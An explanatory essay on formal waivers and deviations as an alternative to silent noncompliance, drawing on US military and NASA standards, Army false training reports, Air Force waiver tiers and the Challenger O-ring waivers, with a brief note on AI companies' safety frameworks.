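# Formal waivers and deviations as an alternative to silent noncompliance

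## What waivers, deviations and exemptions are, and what they replace

A formal exception is a recorded permission not to meet a stated requirement. Space agencies, armed forces and aviation regulators issue them under names such as waiver, deviation and exemption. They do so because people write rules in advance, and eventually a case arises in which following the rule is impossible or far more burdensome than its writers expected.

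The Aviation Suppliers Association's guide *Exemptions, Waivers, Deviations, and Authorizations* describes an ordinary case in which an aircraft has a maintenance fault at an airfield where nobody can repair it. Airworthiness rules don't allow it to fly, and suppose that the nearest suitable workshop is a flight away. The owner can comply by leaving the aircraft idle and bringing mechanics and parts to the airfield, or can fly it out and write nothing down. The owner can also ask the regulator to change the rule for everybody, but that would take a long time and weaken a sensible rule for the sake of one aircraft. Finally, the owner can ask for written permission to make one flight to the workshop, on terms that the regulator sets.

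Flying out and writing nothing down is silent noncompliance, which means breaking a rule without asking, recording or reporting it, sometimes while certifying that one followed it. It is usually the easiest option on the day, but nobody outside the decision has a chance to refuse, and whoever relies on the aircraft next doesn't know that a safety margin is missing. Formal exceptions exist largely to give people an alternative, so if the procedure is too slow or too humiliating to use, people will break the rule silently instead.

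### Three words and several meanings

Broadly, a waiver is written permission not to meet a requirement, and a deviation is written permission, requested in advance, to depart from one. An exemption is relief from a regulation that a regulator grants to a named party, usually with conditions and an end date. Institutions distinguish between these terms differently.

Engineering used to distinguish deviations from waivers by timing. Under *MIL-STD-973*, the Department of Defense's 1992 standard on configuration management (recording what a product's design is supposed to be and controlling every change to it), contractors were to request a deviation before making an item. They requested a waiver when an item already in manufacture, or finished, turned out not to match its documents but still seemed fit for use. The timing changes the pressure on whoever decides, because refusing a deviation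 leads to a redesign or a delay, while refusing a waiver can mean scrapping something that already exists.

NASA's software engineering handbook, in an edition written for an older version of the agency's rules, also distinguishes deviations from waivers, but at a different point. A deviation releases a project from a requirement before the project formally fixes that requirement by placing it under configuration control, and a waiver does so afterwards. A NASA waiver can therefore be granted before any hardware or code exists.

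The US military eventually dropped the distinction. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a 2001 handbook, called both kinds of request deviations because the processing rules were identical and people often confused the terms. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Preparation of Request for Variance Utilizing DD Form 1694* (2017) called both "variances", with a box to tick for pre-production or post-production. According to the training slides in NASA's *Waivers Process* (2007), the agency's engineering and safety managers agreed to stop using "deviation" on new projects, keep "waiver" for relief in general, and reserve "variance" for workplace safety regulation. The software handbook shows "deviation" back in use.

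At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the legal route matters more than the timing. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ* explains that some regulations provide for relief by waiver or deviation, and that an exemption may be possible where a regulation does not. Under the regulation reprinted in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a certificate of waiver authorizes flying "in deviation from" rules on a fixed list. In 2024 Congress added a waiver for drone operators that, according to the FAA's *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), can cover regulations with no waiver provision of their own.

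| Institution | "Deviation" | "Waiver" | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military, 1992 | Requested before manufacture | Requested during or after manufacture | "Engineering change" for a permanent change |
| US military, 2001 | Requested at any stage | No longer in use | |
| US military, 2017 | No longer in use | No longer in use | "Variance", pre-production or post-production |
| NASA, 2007 slides | Not for new projects | Relief from a requirement | "Exception": permanent relief from a requirement that does not apply |
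| NASA, later software handbook | Before the requirement is under configuration control | After it is under configuration control | "Tailoring": the general process of adjusting requirements |
| FAA | Where the regulation provides for it | For listed rules and, since 2024, certain drone operations | "Exemption": relief from a current regulation, by petition |

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes waivers from exemptions in yet another way. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) uses "waiver" when Congress expressly gave the agency authority to grant the exception, and "exemption" when Congress only implied that authority. ACUS also separates both from a decision not to prosecute a violation that has already happened. Such a decision may be reasonable, but it isn't a formal exception because nobody requested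 permission beforehand.

### An exception leaves the rule standing

Waivers, deviations and exemptions all leave the rule itself in place. Under the Department of Defense's 1992 definitions, an approved deviation, unlike an approved engineering change, did not oblige the contractor to rewrite the documents. A deviation covered a set number of units or a set period. If a request covered every unit still to be delivered under the contract, the contractor was supposed to propose an engineering change instead. The FAA makes a similar distinction in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Rulemaking Procedures* (2000), where a petition for exemption is a request for relief from a current regulation and a petition for rulemaking is a request to add, amend or repeal one.

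An exception is usually quicker than a formal change. The 1992 standard gave the government 30 days to decide on a serious deviation and 15 on a minor one. The target for a routine design change affecting matters such as performance or safety was 90 days, although an emergency change had a target of 48 hours. Exceptions exist because they are quicker, but that speed also tempts organizations to keep renewing them when the rule itself needs attention.

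The FAA gave drone operators individual relief before it adopted a general rule. Many US aviation rules assume a pilot on board, and an operator of an unmanned aircraft can't comply with some of them however much it spends. The FAA issued its first approval under a special statutory authority in 2014. In 2016 it adopted a general rule for certain routine flights by unmanned aircraft under 55 pounds, and operators within that rule no longer needed individual relief. ACUS recommends that agencies consider revising a regulation after approving a large number of similar waivers. Revision takes more resources, but it comes with public notice and comment and treats everyone alike.

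An organization that writes its own rules can also revise a rule on the day it would otherwise break it. No departure then appears on the record, because by the time anyone checks, the conduct complies with the revised rule.

### The parts of a complete procedure

A complete procedure has eight parts. The request identifies the rule and includes a reason and a risk assessment. An approving authority other than the requester decides whether to grant it. The permission includes compensating measures and an end date. Other people can see the record, and someone periodically counts every exception in force.

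Naming the specific requirement keeps a waiver or deviation from being applied more broadly than intended. The Department of Defense's *Waiver or Deviation System Safety Report* (1995), a standard format for requests that affect safety, required the contractor to cite the requirement by source document and, where possible, paragraph number. An engineer allowed to skip one test on one valve then can't treat that as permission to skip valve testing in general.

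Requiring a stated reason guards against waivers sought for convenience. The Department of Defense's 2017 form requires the contractor to explain why it cannot comply within the delivery schedule and, where relevant, why it isn't proposing a permanent design change. NASA's 2007 slides bar a project from declaring a requirement non-applicable because it is "too hard, expensive, or time consuming". Such a project can still seek a waiver, but it has to admit that the requirement applies.

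The risk assessment is most useful when it compares the risk of the proposed alternative with the risk of the requirement as written. The Department of Defense's 1995 format required the contractor to compare the mishap potential of the two and to add a narrative account of the risk in accepting the request. The comparison shows how much protection would be lost. Without it, the approving authority has a detailed account of the harm from refusing, because the requester will always supply one, but only a vague idea of the harm from approving.

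Requiring someone other than the requester to give approval is meant to stop people under schedule pressure from excusing themselves. At its Armstrong Flight Research Center, NASA (2021) requires signatures from the project, a technical authority and the head of the branch responsible for the requirement, among others. Technical authorities are engineering, safety or medical officials who oversee projects independently. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace this arrangement to the investigation of the Columbia accident.

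The 2007 slides give the underlying principle that whoever agreed to establish a requirement must agree to waive it, unless they have formally delegated that power. In the slides' pressure vessel example, NASA as a whole requires a safety factor of *N*, and a project that distrusts a new technology sets itself a stricter factor, *N* + *m*. The project may later drop the extra *m* on its own authority, since it added it. To go below the agency's figure, to *N* − *x*, it needs approval from the appropriate technical authority.

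The military classifies requests as critical, major or minor so that the more serious ones get more scrutiny. In 1992 the Department of Defense classed any departure involving safety as critical, reserved critical and major requests for a government contracting officer, and told contractors not to submit critical requests except in unusual circumstances. By 2001 a critical request needed the commanding officer's approval. But the contractor proposed the classification, and the government ruled on it only if the two sides disagreed. A contractor could therefore get a major waiver through a local review board by calling it minor, if nobody objected.

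Compensating measures are meant to keep the organization from absorbing all the added risk. The FAA attaches conditions and limitations to drone exemptions and waivers, based on the safety case for the operation. The military usually seeks compensation from the contractor instead. Under the 2001 handbook, the contracting officer had to negotiate something of value in return for accepting goods below specification, and under the 2017 form, a lower price is expected for variances found after production. This removes the profit in delivering substandard work but doesn't make the item safer.

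A waiver with an end date must be justified again if it is to continue. FAA certificates of waiver give relief only to the degree and for the period they state, according to *AIM Decoded*, Angle of Attack's reprint of the agency's manual for pilots. NASA's handbook rules out permanent relief for software because projects reuse code on later missions, or give it a more critical role on the same one, and the original judgment about risk may no longer hold. ACUS asks for less, recommending that agencies announce how long a waiver lasts, "even if indefinite", which informs the public but doesn't require anyone to review the waiver.

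The record helps people who took no part in the decision. NASA archives waivers and deviations with the project's files because engineers find it hard to recall, years into a project, why someone approved a departure. A public record also makes favoritism visible. The FAA places its exemption decisions in a public docket, and ACUS recommends published written explanations so that parties in the same position can expect the same treatment. The 2024 drone waivers are less open, since the FAA can grant them without first inviting public comment.

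Counting waivers and deviations is the step most easily left out. Under the 1992 standard, a contractor that needed the same deviation for the same item more than twice had to discuss with the government whether the requirement should change. The Department of Defense's current form still has a box for recurrence, where the contractor must explain why earlier corrective action failed. But a recurrence check covers only one requirement at a time. Ten waivers of ten different requirements on one ship would not trigger it, though together they might remove most of the ship's margin. Only a periodic count of all waivers and deviations in force would reveal that accumulation.

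### Safety frameworks, and the question of respectable risk

Companies that build the most capable AI systems set themselves rules that they may one day be unable or unwilling to follow. These rules appear in a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for, such as help with making biological weapons, and the safeguards it will apply when it finds them. The company writes the framework and, for the most part, judges its own compliance.

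The argument for formal exceptions, in such a company as in a navy or a space agency, is that the organization can refuse, limit, monitor and end a departure that is put in writing, but not a hidden one. The argument against them is that approval changes how people see the risk. Once an official has approved a condition, it no longer looks like a violation, and each exception that ends without an accident makes the next easier to grant. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Any exception procedure should therefore be judged on whether recording departures reduces the risk or makes it seem acceptable.

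Written rules differ on how to treat repeated requests. The US military treats them as a warning that either the requirement is too strict or the contractor has failed to fix its process. Under the FAA's General Rulemaking Procedures, by contrast, a petition for relief identical to exemptions already granted gives the agency a reason to skip public comment. Skipping comment is sensible if the earlier review was sound and circumstances haven't changed, but if that review was wrong, it removes one chance for an outsider to notice the error.

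## The US Army and Air Force: more requirements than time, and who may waive them

The US Army has at times required more training than its units had days to do it in, and soldiers have coped partly by certifying training that never took place. *Stifled Innovation?* (Wong, 2002) compared the training days available to a company commander, who typically leads a hundred or more soldiers, with the days that required training would take. Leonard Wong, a retired officer at the Army War College, and a group of students there subtracted 109 days a year for weekends, federal holidays, payday activities and a half-day schedule around Christmas, which left 256. They then found more than 100 separate requirements in regulations, policy letters and training guidance from Army headquarters down to the brigade. They estimated the time each one took, such as about an hour a year for a class on the benefits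 of an honorable discharge. The total was 297 days, 41 more than were available.

The real shortfall would be smaller if one field exercise could meet several requirements at once, and larger if the count included the other tasks with which senior commanders kept interrupting training. But a later inspection supports the general finding. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations where companies were going through the Army's deployment cycle, and at none of them could companies finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

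Wong found that commanders coped by choosing which requirements to skip, usually classes unconnected to the unit's mission, because the effect of skipping them was less noticeable. This finding does not show what commanders told their superiors.

### What officers said about their reports

Thirteen years later, Wong took up that question in *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), written with Stephen Gerras, another retired officer at the War College. The two held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two Army posts, majors at a third, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many of the officers began by denying that they had ever filed a false report. After about 20 minutes they started talking about "fudging" or "checking the box", and then gave examples more freely.

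One captain described an online course that every soldier had to take at a time when computers were scarce. A nine-man squad would pick its cleverest member, who took the course nine times and printed a certificate for each man. Another captain, new to his platoon, walked in on his sergeant printing certificates with other people's names on them. A third described sexual assault prevention training in a combat zone, where the company gathered its platoons around the radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and reported the quarterly training as done. Officers also routinely invented dates for required counseling sessions that nobody had held, making sure the dates didn't fall on a weekend.

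The people receiving these reports knew they were unreliable. Staff officers in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they didn't trust their own compliance data, and one said that he used to send in inaccurate figures himself. A colonel described a brigade report due on Friday, for which battalions had to report on Thursday and companies on Wednesday, so the companies were describing events that hadn't happened yet.

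Discussions like these are good evidence that a practice exists and of how it works. Officers of different ranks at different posts described similar tricks, and they were admitting to something discreditable, which makes invention less likely. However, Wong and Gerras don't say how many people they spoke to or what share admitted to false reports, and they chose which remarks to print. They write that Army officers lie in the routine performance of their duties, but their interviews can't establish how many officers do so, how often, or whether the Army is worse than other large bureaucracies. To learn that, somebody would have to compare a sample of signed training records with what the soldiers had done.

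### Whether too many rules cause false reports

Wong and Gerras put most of the blame on the number of requirements. If a commander can't meet them all, some reports must either admit a shortfall or be false. Admitting a shortfall was risky in an Army that tolerated few mistakes, while a false report usually took only a signature or a ticked box. After enough repetitions, officers stopped seeing a moral choice, which Wong and Gerras call ethical fading, a term from behavioral ethics.

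The argument is persuasive for training, where units had more requirements than time. It explains less of what officers said about other reports. One colonel said that ratings of partner forces dropped when an American unit arrived and improved when it was ready to leave. Some units reported shortages of equipment they had never lost so that the Army would send more. One captain changed a distance in a report on a roadside bomb so that a lieutenant he needed during a handover would not be evacuated. A shorter training calendar would not have removed any of these motives. The War College had also found inaccurate reporting to be "rampant throughout the Army" in 1970, long before the Army required online courses, though a captain quoted then also complained of impossible demands.

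Officers told Wong and Gerras that they lied only about trivial things, and some said that they reported enemy contact and casualties promptly and accurately. But they disagreed about what was trivial. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by accident, if the unit could deal with it locally. Others, particularly in combat units, considered an accidental firing a serious breach that a leader had to report. Since nobody could discuss the matter openly, each officer decided privately what was trivial enough to lie about, and superiors could not tell which reports were truthful.

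### Why nobody asked for a waiver

A commander whose required training exceeded the available time by 41 days could, in principle, have asked for relief from some of it. Wong and Gerras don't discuss waivers, so officers' reasons for not asking can only be inferred from what they said about admitting noncompliance.

Reputation is the most obvious reason. One officer described a company commander who truthfully reports that 85% of his soldiers have taken an hour-long class on human trafficking, when every other commander in the Army has reported 100%. His peers' false reports make his honest one look like a failure of leadership. The Army was also shrinking at the time, and another officer compared his colleagues to vultures who would go after whoever told the truth. A commander who requests a waiver admits the same kind of shortfall earlier, in a signed document.

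Captains probably also had trouble knowing whom to ask. The requirements Wong described came from six levels of command, and most of those unrelated to a unit's mission came from Army headquarters and the major commands, far above a captain. Company commanders usually cut these classes first when time ran short, although many considered them valuable. A captain who wanted a waiver would have had to find out which office had imposed a class and whether anyone closer to him could excuse his company from it.

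Units and soldiers had no way to decline many of their requirements. According to Wong and Gerras, units could rarely report that they hadn't finished the pre-deployment checklist, and a soldier couldn't choose to skip sexual assault prevention training for a quarter to do more pressing work.

Asking for a waiver also takes time, which these officers lacked. In Iraq and Afghanistan, every contact with the enemy required a slide presentation, and a senior officer said that people left contacts unreported to avoid the work. Another officer said that some companies under rocket or mortar attack fired back without an accurate location for the target and without asking permission, and that people in the battalion knew and said nothing. Officers could easily have skipped a waiver procedure too if it demanded a separate form for each of a hundred requirements.

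### The Air Force's tiers

Wong and Gerras believed that the whole US military had this problem. One of their examples was an Air Force base where nearly half the nuclear missile launch officers had taken part in cheating on an exam or had known about it. The Air Force does at least tell its units where to send waiver requests. In its instructions, a mark such as "T-2" after a requirement shows how high the request must go. The current rules are in Department of the Air Force Manual 90-161, *Publishing Processes and Procedures*, dated 18 October 2023, with a change of July 2025 and a correction of May 2026. The manual also covers the Space Force, which has its own equivalents of the commands below.

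| Tier | When the Air Force uses it | Who may approve a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| T-0 | The requirement comes from outside, for example from a statute or the Department of Defense | Only the outside authority |
| T-1 | Noncompliance creates a strong risk of death, injury, mission failure, legal jeopardy or fraud | The commander of a major command, in coordination with the official who approved the rule |
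| T-2 | Noncompliance creates a moderate risk of such harm | The commander of a major command, who may delegate as far down as the first general above the unit |
| T-3 | The risk is relatively remote | The wing commander, who may delegate as far down as a squadron commander |

A squadron can therefore get a minor rule waived without a general's approval. For a T-1 requirement, the official who approved the rule takes part in the decision and settles any dispute, which is close to NASA's principle that whoever agreed to a requirement must agree to waive it. At the lower tiers, the office that wrote the rule only learns of the waiver afterwards. The decision is least independent at T-3, where a squadron commander with delegated authority could apparently waive a requirement for his own squadron.

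The tiers don't always match the level of physical danger. The manual's examples of T-1 requirements include the 30 October deadline for annual inspection reports. If offices mark too many of their own rules T-1, minor waiver requests go to distant generals, and units again have a reason not to report noncompliance.

The unit's commander must make the request in writing. The request must cite and reproduce the requirement and give one of three reasons: compliance would create an unacceptable risk, it would cost more than it is worth, or the unit lacks the resources. It must also state how long the unit needs the waiver, what will happen without it and, "if available", what compensating measures the unit will take. The approving commander should answer within 30 days and can grant the request, refuse it or change its terms.

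The Air Force treats an approved waiver as one named commander's acceptance of risk, so the waiver lapses 90 days after that commander leaves unless the successor decides to accept the risk and renews it. A waiver also lasts no longer than the period requested. Expiry helps only if someone acts on it. The Navy, for example, kept destroyers based in Japan at sea after their certifications had expired.

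While the waiver is in force, the unit must apply the agreed safeguards, keep reassessing the risk and work toward compliance. Both commanders file the waiver, and the office responsible for the rule receives a copy within 30 days. An office that receives many waivers for one requirement can then see that something is wrong with the requirement. The Air National Guard also keeps a central repository of approved and disapproved waivers. But the manual's chapter on waivers doesn't require anyone to count all the waivers in force at a unit.

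### A late course, handled silently and by waiver

Suppose everyone in a 120-person squadron must complete a two-hour online course on handling personal records by 30 September. By late August, 102 of them have done it. The other 18 are on a maintenance shift that the squadron can't interrupt without canceling flights.

If the squadron handles the problem silently, one person with a list of names spends a few afternoons on it, and the squadron reports 100% completion. The wing commander cannot refuse or ask for a safeguard, and 18 people keep handling personal records without the training. The office that runs the course sees full completion and concludes that squadrons have time for it, so it sets the same deadline next year and perhaps makes the course an hour longer.

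Now suppose the requirement carries a T-3 mark and the squadron commander writes to the wing commander instead. He quotes the requirement, explains that he can't release the shift, and asks for 60 days. He offers to give the 18 a short briefing and keep them away from personal records until they have taken the course. The wing commander agrees to the safeguards but allows only 45 days. The squadron reports 85% with a waiver for the rest, and the office that runs the course gets a copy.

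If the rule were marked T-1, the same request would go to the major command and to the official who approved the rule, which is a lot of senior attention for a two-hour course for 18 people. If it were marked T-0, nobody in the Air Force could grant the waiver, and the squadron would have to take the shift off the flight line or send a request through headquarters to the outside authority.

If the squadron notices the problem only on 29 September, the commander can still ask for a retroactive waiver. The Air Force allows these where someone understood and accepted the risk but had no time to complete the form, and it forbids using them to excuse failures that inspectors have found. Retroactive waivers are useful in an emergency, but they also let people skip a requirement first and seek permission later, and it may be hard to prove that anyone had accepted the risk at the time.

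The manual contains no data on whether tiering has reduced false reporting, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Tiers show units whom to ask for a waiver and give them a legitimate way to decline most requirements. They do much less to protect reputations, since the squadron commander in the example still has to tell the person who rates his performance that he missed a target. They also don't give units more time. A unit that can't meet 30 requirements needs 30 waivers, and must consider renewing many of them whenever the approving commander changes.

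### The Army's remedy: fewer requirements

Wong and Gerras recommended that senior leaders cut the number of requirements, check minor ones by sampling or audit instead of requiring an officer's signature, and accept honest reports of 85% compliance in some areas. The Army has since made several rounds of cuts. In 2018 it ended some stand-alone requirements, including classes on improvised explosives and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army secretary releases reduction requirement memos to improve readiness*. In May 2024 it dropped nearly 350 hours of online courses that had counted toward promotion. Soldiers weren't supposed to do online training in their own time, but many spent evenings and weekends on it, according to Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025).

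The Army revised its main training regulation in 2025, reducing the list of mandatory subjects from 24 to 17. It made six subjects optional at the commander's discretion and removed one, according to the U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness*. The optional subjects include the law of war, and chemical and nuclear threats, as NGAUS, the National Guard's association, reported. The Army had already cut the requirement on chemical and nuclear threats in 2018, which suggests that requirements can persist or return after they are cut. In February 2026 the U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026) changed how often soldiers must take those two courses. The online cybersecurity course went from once a year to once every five years, and commanders became responsible for cybersecurity training, according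 to DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* (2026).

Removing a rule has a clear advantage over waiving it, because nobody has to request an exemption or has a reason to lie about complying. But it is hard to find enough rules to remove. Of the 297 days that Wong counted, 254 went to training for the unit's mission and 43 to everything else. He calculated that halving the 43 would return at most 21 days, about half the shortfall. Abolishing all 43 would leave a commander with two free days in the year. The proportions may have changed since 2002, but divisions and lower headquarters imposed most of the mission training, and shortening the list at Army headquarters doesn't stop them from adding more. Wong and Gerras therefore wanted a central authority to review directives from every level of command.

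Deciding which rules to cut also requires knowing which ones work. The Army justified the cybersecurity change by saying that annual training had produced no better outcomes than less burdensome ways of keeping soldiers aware of the risks. The Army may be right, but if squads were still sending one soldier to take the course for everyone, the comparison would show little benefit even if the course worked. If those squads had asked for waivers instead, the Army could have compared soldiers who took the course with soldiers who didn't.

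## The Challenger seal: a waiver granted again before each flight

Unlike the Army officers whom Wong and Gerras interviewed, who hid their shortfalls from their superiors, NASA's shuttle managers recorded theirs in signed documents, but this did not prevent a fatal accident. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board, because a joint in its right solid rocket booster had failed. NASA had waived a safety requirement for that type of joint nearly three years earlier. After a neighboring joint was damaged in 1985, a project manager also barred launches, then waived the bar for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces both decisions through documents and the testimony of the people who made them.

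### The waiver of March 1983

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, kept the burning gas inside at each joint between segments, which NASA called a field joint. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, expected the pressure of ignition to tighten the joint, but in a 1977 test the joint opened, which loosened the rings just when they had to seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in writing for two years. One of their memos called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", but Thiokol kept the design.

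NASA rated components by what would happen if they failed. In 1980 it rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning that the crew could die only if both rings failed. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once pressure passed about 40% of the expected maximum. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that it might not, and on 17 December they changed the rating to Criticality 1, which meant that the joint had no reliable backup.

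The joint now fell short of a 1977 requirement that shuttle subsystems be at least "fail-safe", or able to suffer one failure and still end the mission successfully, so it needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at NASA headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle officials told the Rogers Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection between the waiver and the flight.

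Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the justification. He cited leak tests, test firings and the record of the Titan rocket, which had flown safely with a single O-ring in each joint. He also cited a test suggesting that the second ring would stay in place after all. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program in Houston, testified that he had expected two working seals except when small errors in the parts' dimensions added up. Weeks said he had relied on a 1980 review, and that people in the program thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

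These reasons don't fit the request. NASA was waiving the need for a backup, and the officials were comfortable doing so largely because they thought they usually had one. If they were right, the joint hardly needed a waiver; otherwise, they had much less reason to grant it. Lunney's exception for badly matched parts isn't in the waiver, so a later reader could not have checked whether it held.

Many people who needed to know about the change did not. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said afterwards that he would have insisted on a new design if he had known. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal". Most paperwork on the joint's problems continued to list it as 1R, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall's tracking system still did so five weeks after the accident.

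### The launch constraint of July 1985

Thiokol and NASA had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Gas first burned a ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and damage became common from early 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA headquarters accepted the next flight on that margin of about 5%.

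The calculation proved wrong in 1985. In June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. This joint connects the booster's exhaust nozzle to its case. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches, compared with the 0.070 Thiokol had predicted in February, and apparently had never sealed. The backup ring had held but had lost 0.032 inches, compared with a predicted 0.004.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, an open problem this serious was a reason not to launch until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight. But Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint, and he did so for every flight that followed.

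His reason was that the usual leak check, at 100 pounds per square inch, could miss a bad ring because the putty packed into the joint held the air back. Marshall would now test nozzle joints at 200 pounds, enough to blow through the putty. This was a poor compensating measure because the air left holes in the putty that directed hot gas onto the rings at ignition. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Rogers Commission that they had known about this effect. By the time headquarters heard of the remedy, Marshall had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had come back eroded.

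Of the six flights that Mulloy allowed by waiver, five returned with new signs of heat or erosion in a nozzle joint. In November 1985 gas again got past a first ring. Mulloy kept granting waivers because he understood the constraint to allow flights as long as the damage was no worse than before. He testified that it obliged him to show at each flight review that the latest observations were "within our experience base".

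The constraint did not formally cover the field joints, one of which failed and destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why not, since the erosion analysis had just proved wrong for the nozzle joint. He answered that he hadn't really thought about it, but that the first ring in a field joint had always sealed. The omission matters less than it seems, because the same booster carried both kinds of joint, and a constraint that really stopped launches would have grounded both.

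| | Redundancy waiver, 1983 | Launch constraint waivers, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Field joint | Nozzle joint |
| What NASA set aside | The need for a working backup seal | A bar on launching with an unresolved problem |
| Who approved it | Weeks, at headquarters | Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint |
| Main reason | The first ring should hold, and the second usually would | A stronger leak check would find bad rings |
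| Coverage | The joint design | One flight at a time, six times |
| Senior people who did not know | The chief engineer and the chief astronaut | The head of space flight and the shuttle program manager |

Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, chaired the final review before each launch. According to the Rogers Commission, neither he nor Arnold Aldrich, by then the program manager, knew about the constraint or its six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's flight. Moore had heard about the nozzle damage in July, along with an assurance that the higher test pressure would deal with it. A NASA procedure required project offices to report launch constraints to the program manager, but nobody reported this one. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone", but the Commission found no mention of the constraint in any flight review briefing.

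In December 1985 Thiokol wrote to Marshall proposing to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they rejected the proposal, but on 23 January somebody marked the problem closed by mistake. Because the system no longer listed an open problem that needed a waiver, Challenger took off five days later with none on record.

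### Whether anyone broke the rules

*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarizes the official verdict that managers knew or should have known the joints were dangerous, but neither told senior officials nor acted in time. The Rogers Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

That phrase came from the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission. In his appendix to the report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. On an earlier flight, gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, and officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a ring failed only when cut to the full radius. Feynman answered that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under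 its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor. Nobody had designed the rings to burn, so any burning meant that engineers didn't understand the joint.

Feynman found the same decline in standards for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule let an engine fly for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice that time without failure. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the earliest crack had appeared, and came to count only a fully broken blade as a failure. NASA had an argument for each step. Feynman saw no such decline in the flight software, where a separate group tested the code as a hostile customer would and treated every late error as serious.

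Vaughan, who coined the term "normalization of deviance", at first held a view close to the Commission's. She chose the case as an example of misconduct, in which an organization breaks safety rules to meet its goals. Partway through the hearing transcripts, she decided that she "had made a tremendous mistake", she told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*). Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reprints a passage in which she describes examining the three most controversial apparent violations and finding "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". She thought the commissioners had misunderstood the waiver process, taking "waive" to mean brushing a requirement aside, when at NASA it was a formal procedure with its own documents.

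Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, explains the accident as a mistake that built up through official procedures. Each time a sign of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. They compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard dropped a little each time without anyone deciding to lower it. On this account nobody was gambling, because engineers had analyzed the risk before every acceptance and believed the analysis.

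Much of the testimony supports her. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had warned in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", told the Rogers Commission that he had a "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". He meant conditions the shuttle had already flown in. Lunney and Weeks also seem to have believed what they signed.

Vaughan's claim about the rules is too broad if it covers everything that happened in 1985. Mulloy was entitled to waive the constraint, but the failure to report it breached a written requirement. In his defense, NASA had cut back in 1983 on the problems Marshall had to report to the program office, and the Rogers Commission complained that the agency's reporting rules were scattered across many documents, so a manager could have lost track of them in good faith. Still, because the approvals largely followed the rules while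 the reporting did not, the Commission and Vaughan can both be right about the part each emphasizes.

The disagreement affects the remedy. If managers had knowingly gambled, NASA could have replaced them, but if ordinary engineers made the same decision by following a legitimate procedure, their successors probably would too. The investigation of the later Columbia accident reached conclusions much like Vaughan's, but that isn't independent support, because she wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*.

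### How much 24 safe flights could prove

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's twenty-fifth. The previous 24 flights had all returned, and officials treated that record as evidence of safety.

If every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117. So 24 flights without a loss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. The six flights under the waived constraint are weaker evidence on their own, since the same formula gives a limit of 39%.

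According to Feynman, working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 safe flights was weak evidence for choosing between these figures, because it had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and almost a 100% chance if management was right. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in management's. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100 would take about 300 flights without a loss. Showing that it was no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000, or one every day for some 820 years.

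The formula assumes that all flights were alike, which favors NASA. On the coldest launch before Challenger, the joints were at 53°F. The Rogers Commission put Challenger's at 31°F, so none of the 24 safe flights had tested the joints at that temperature.

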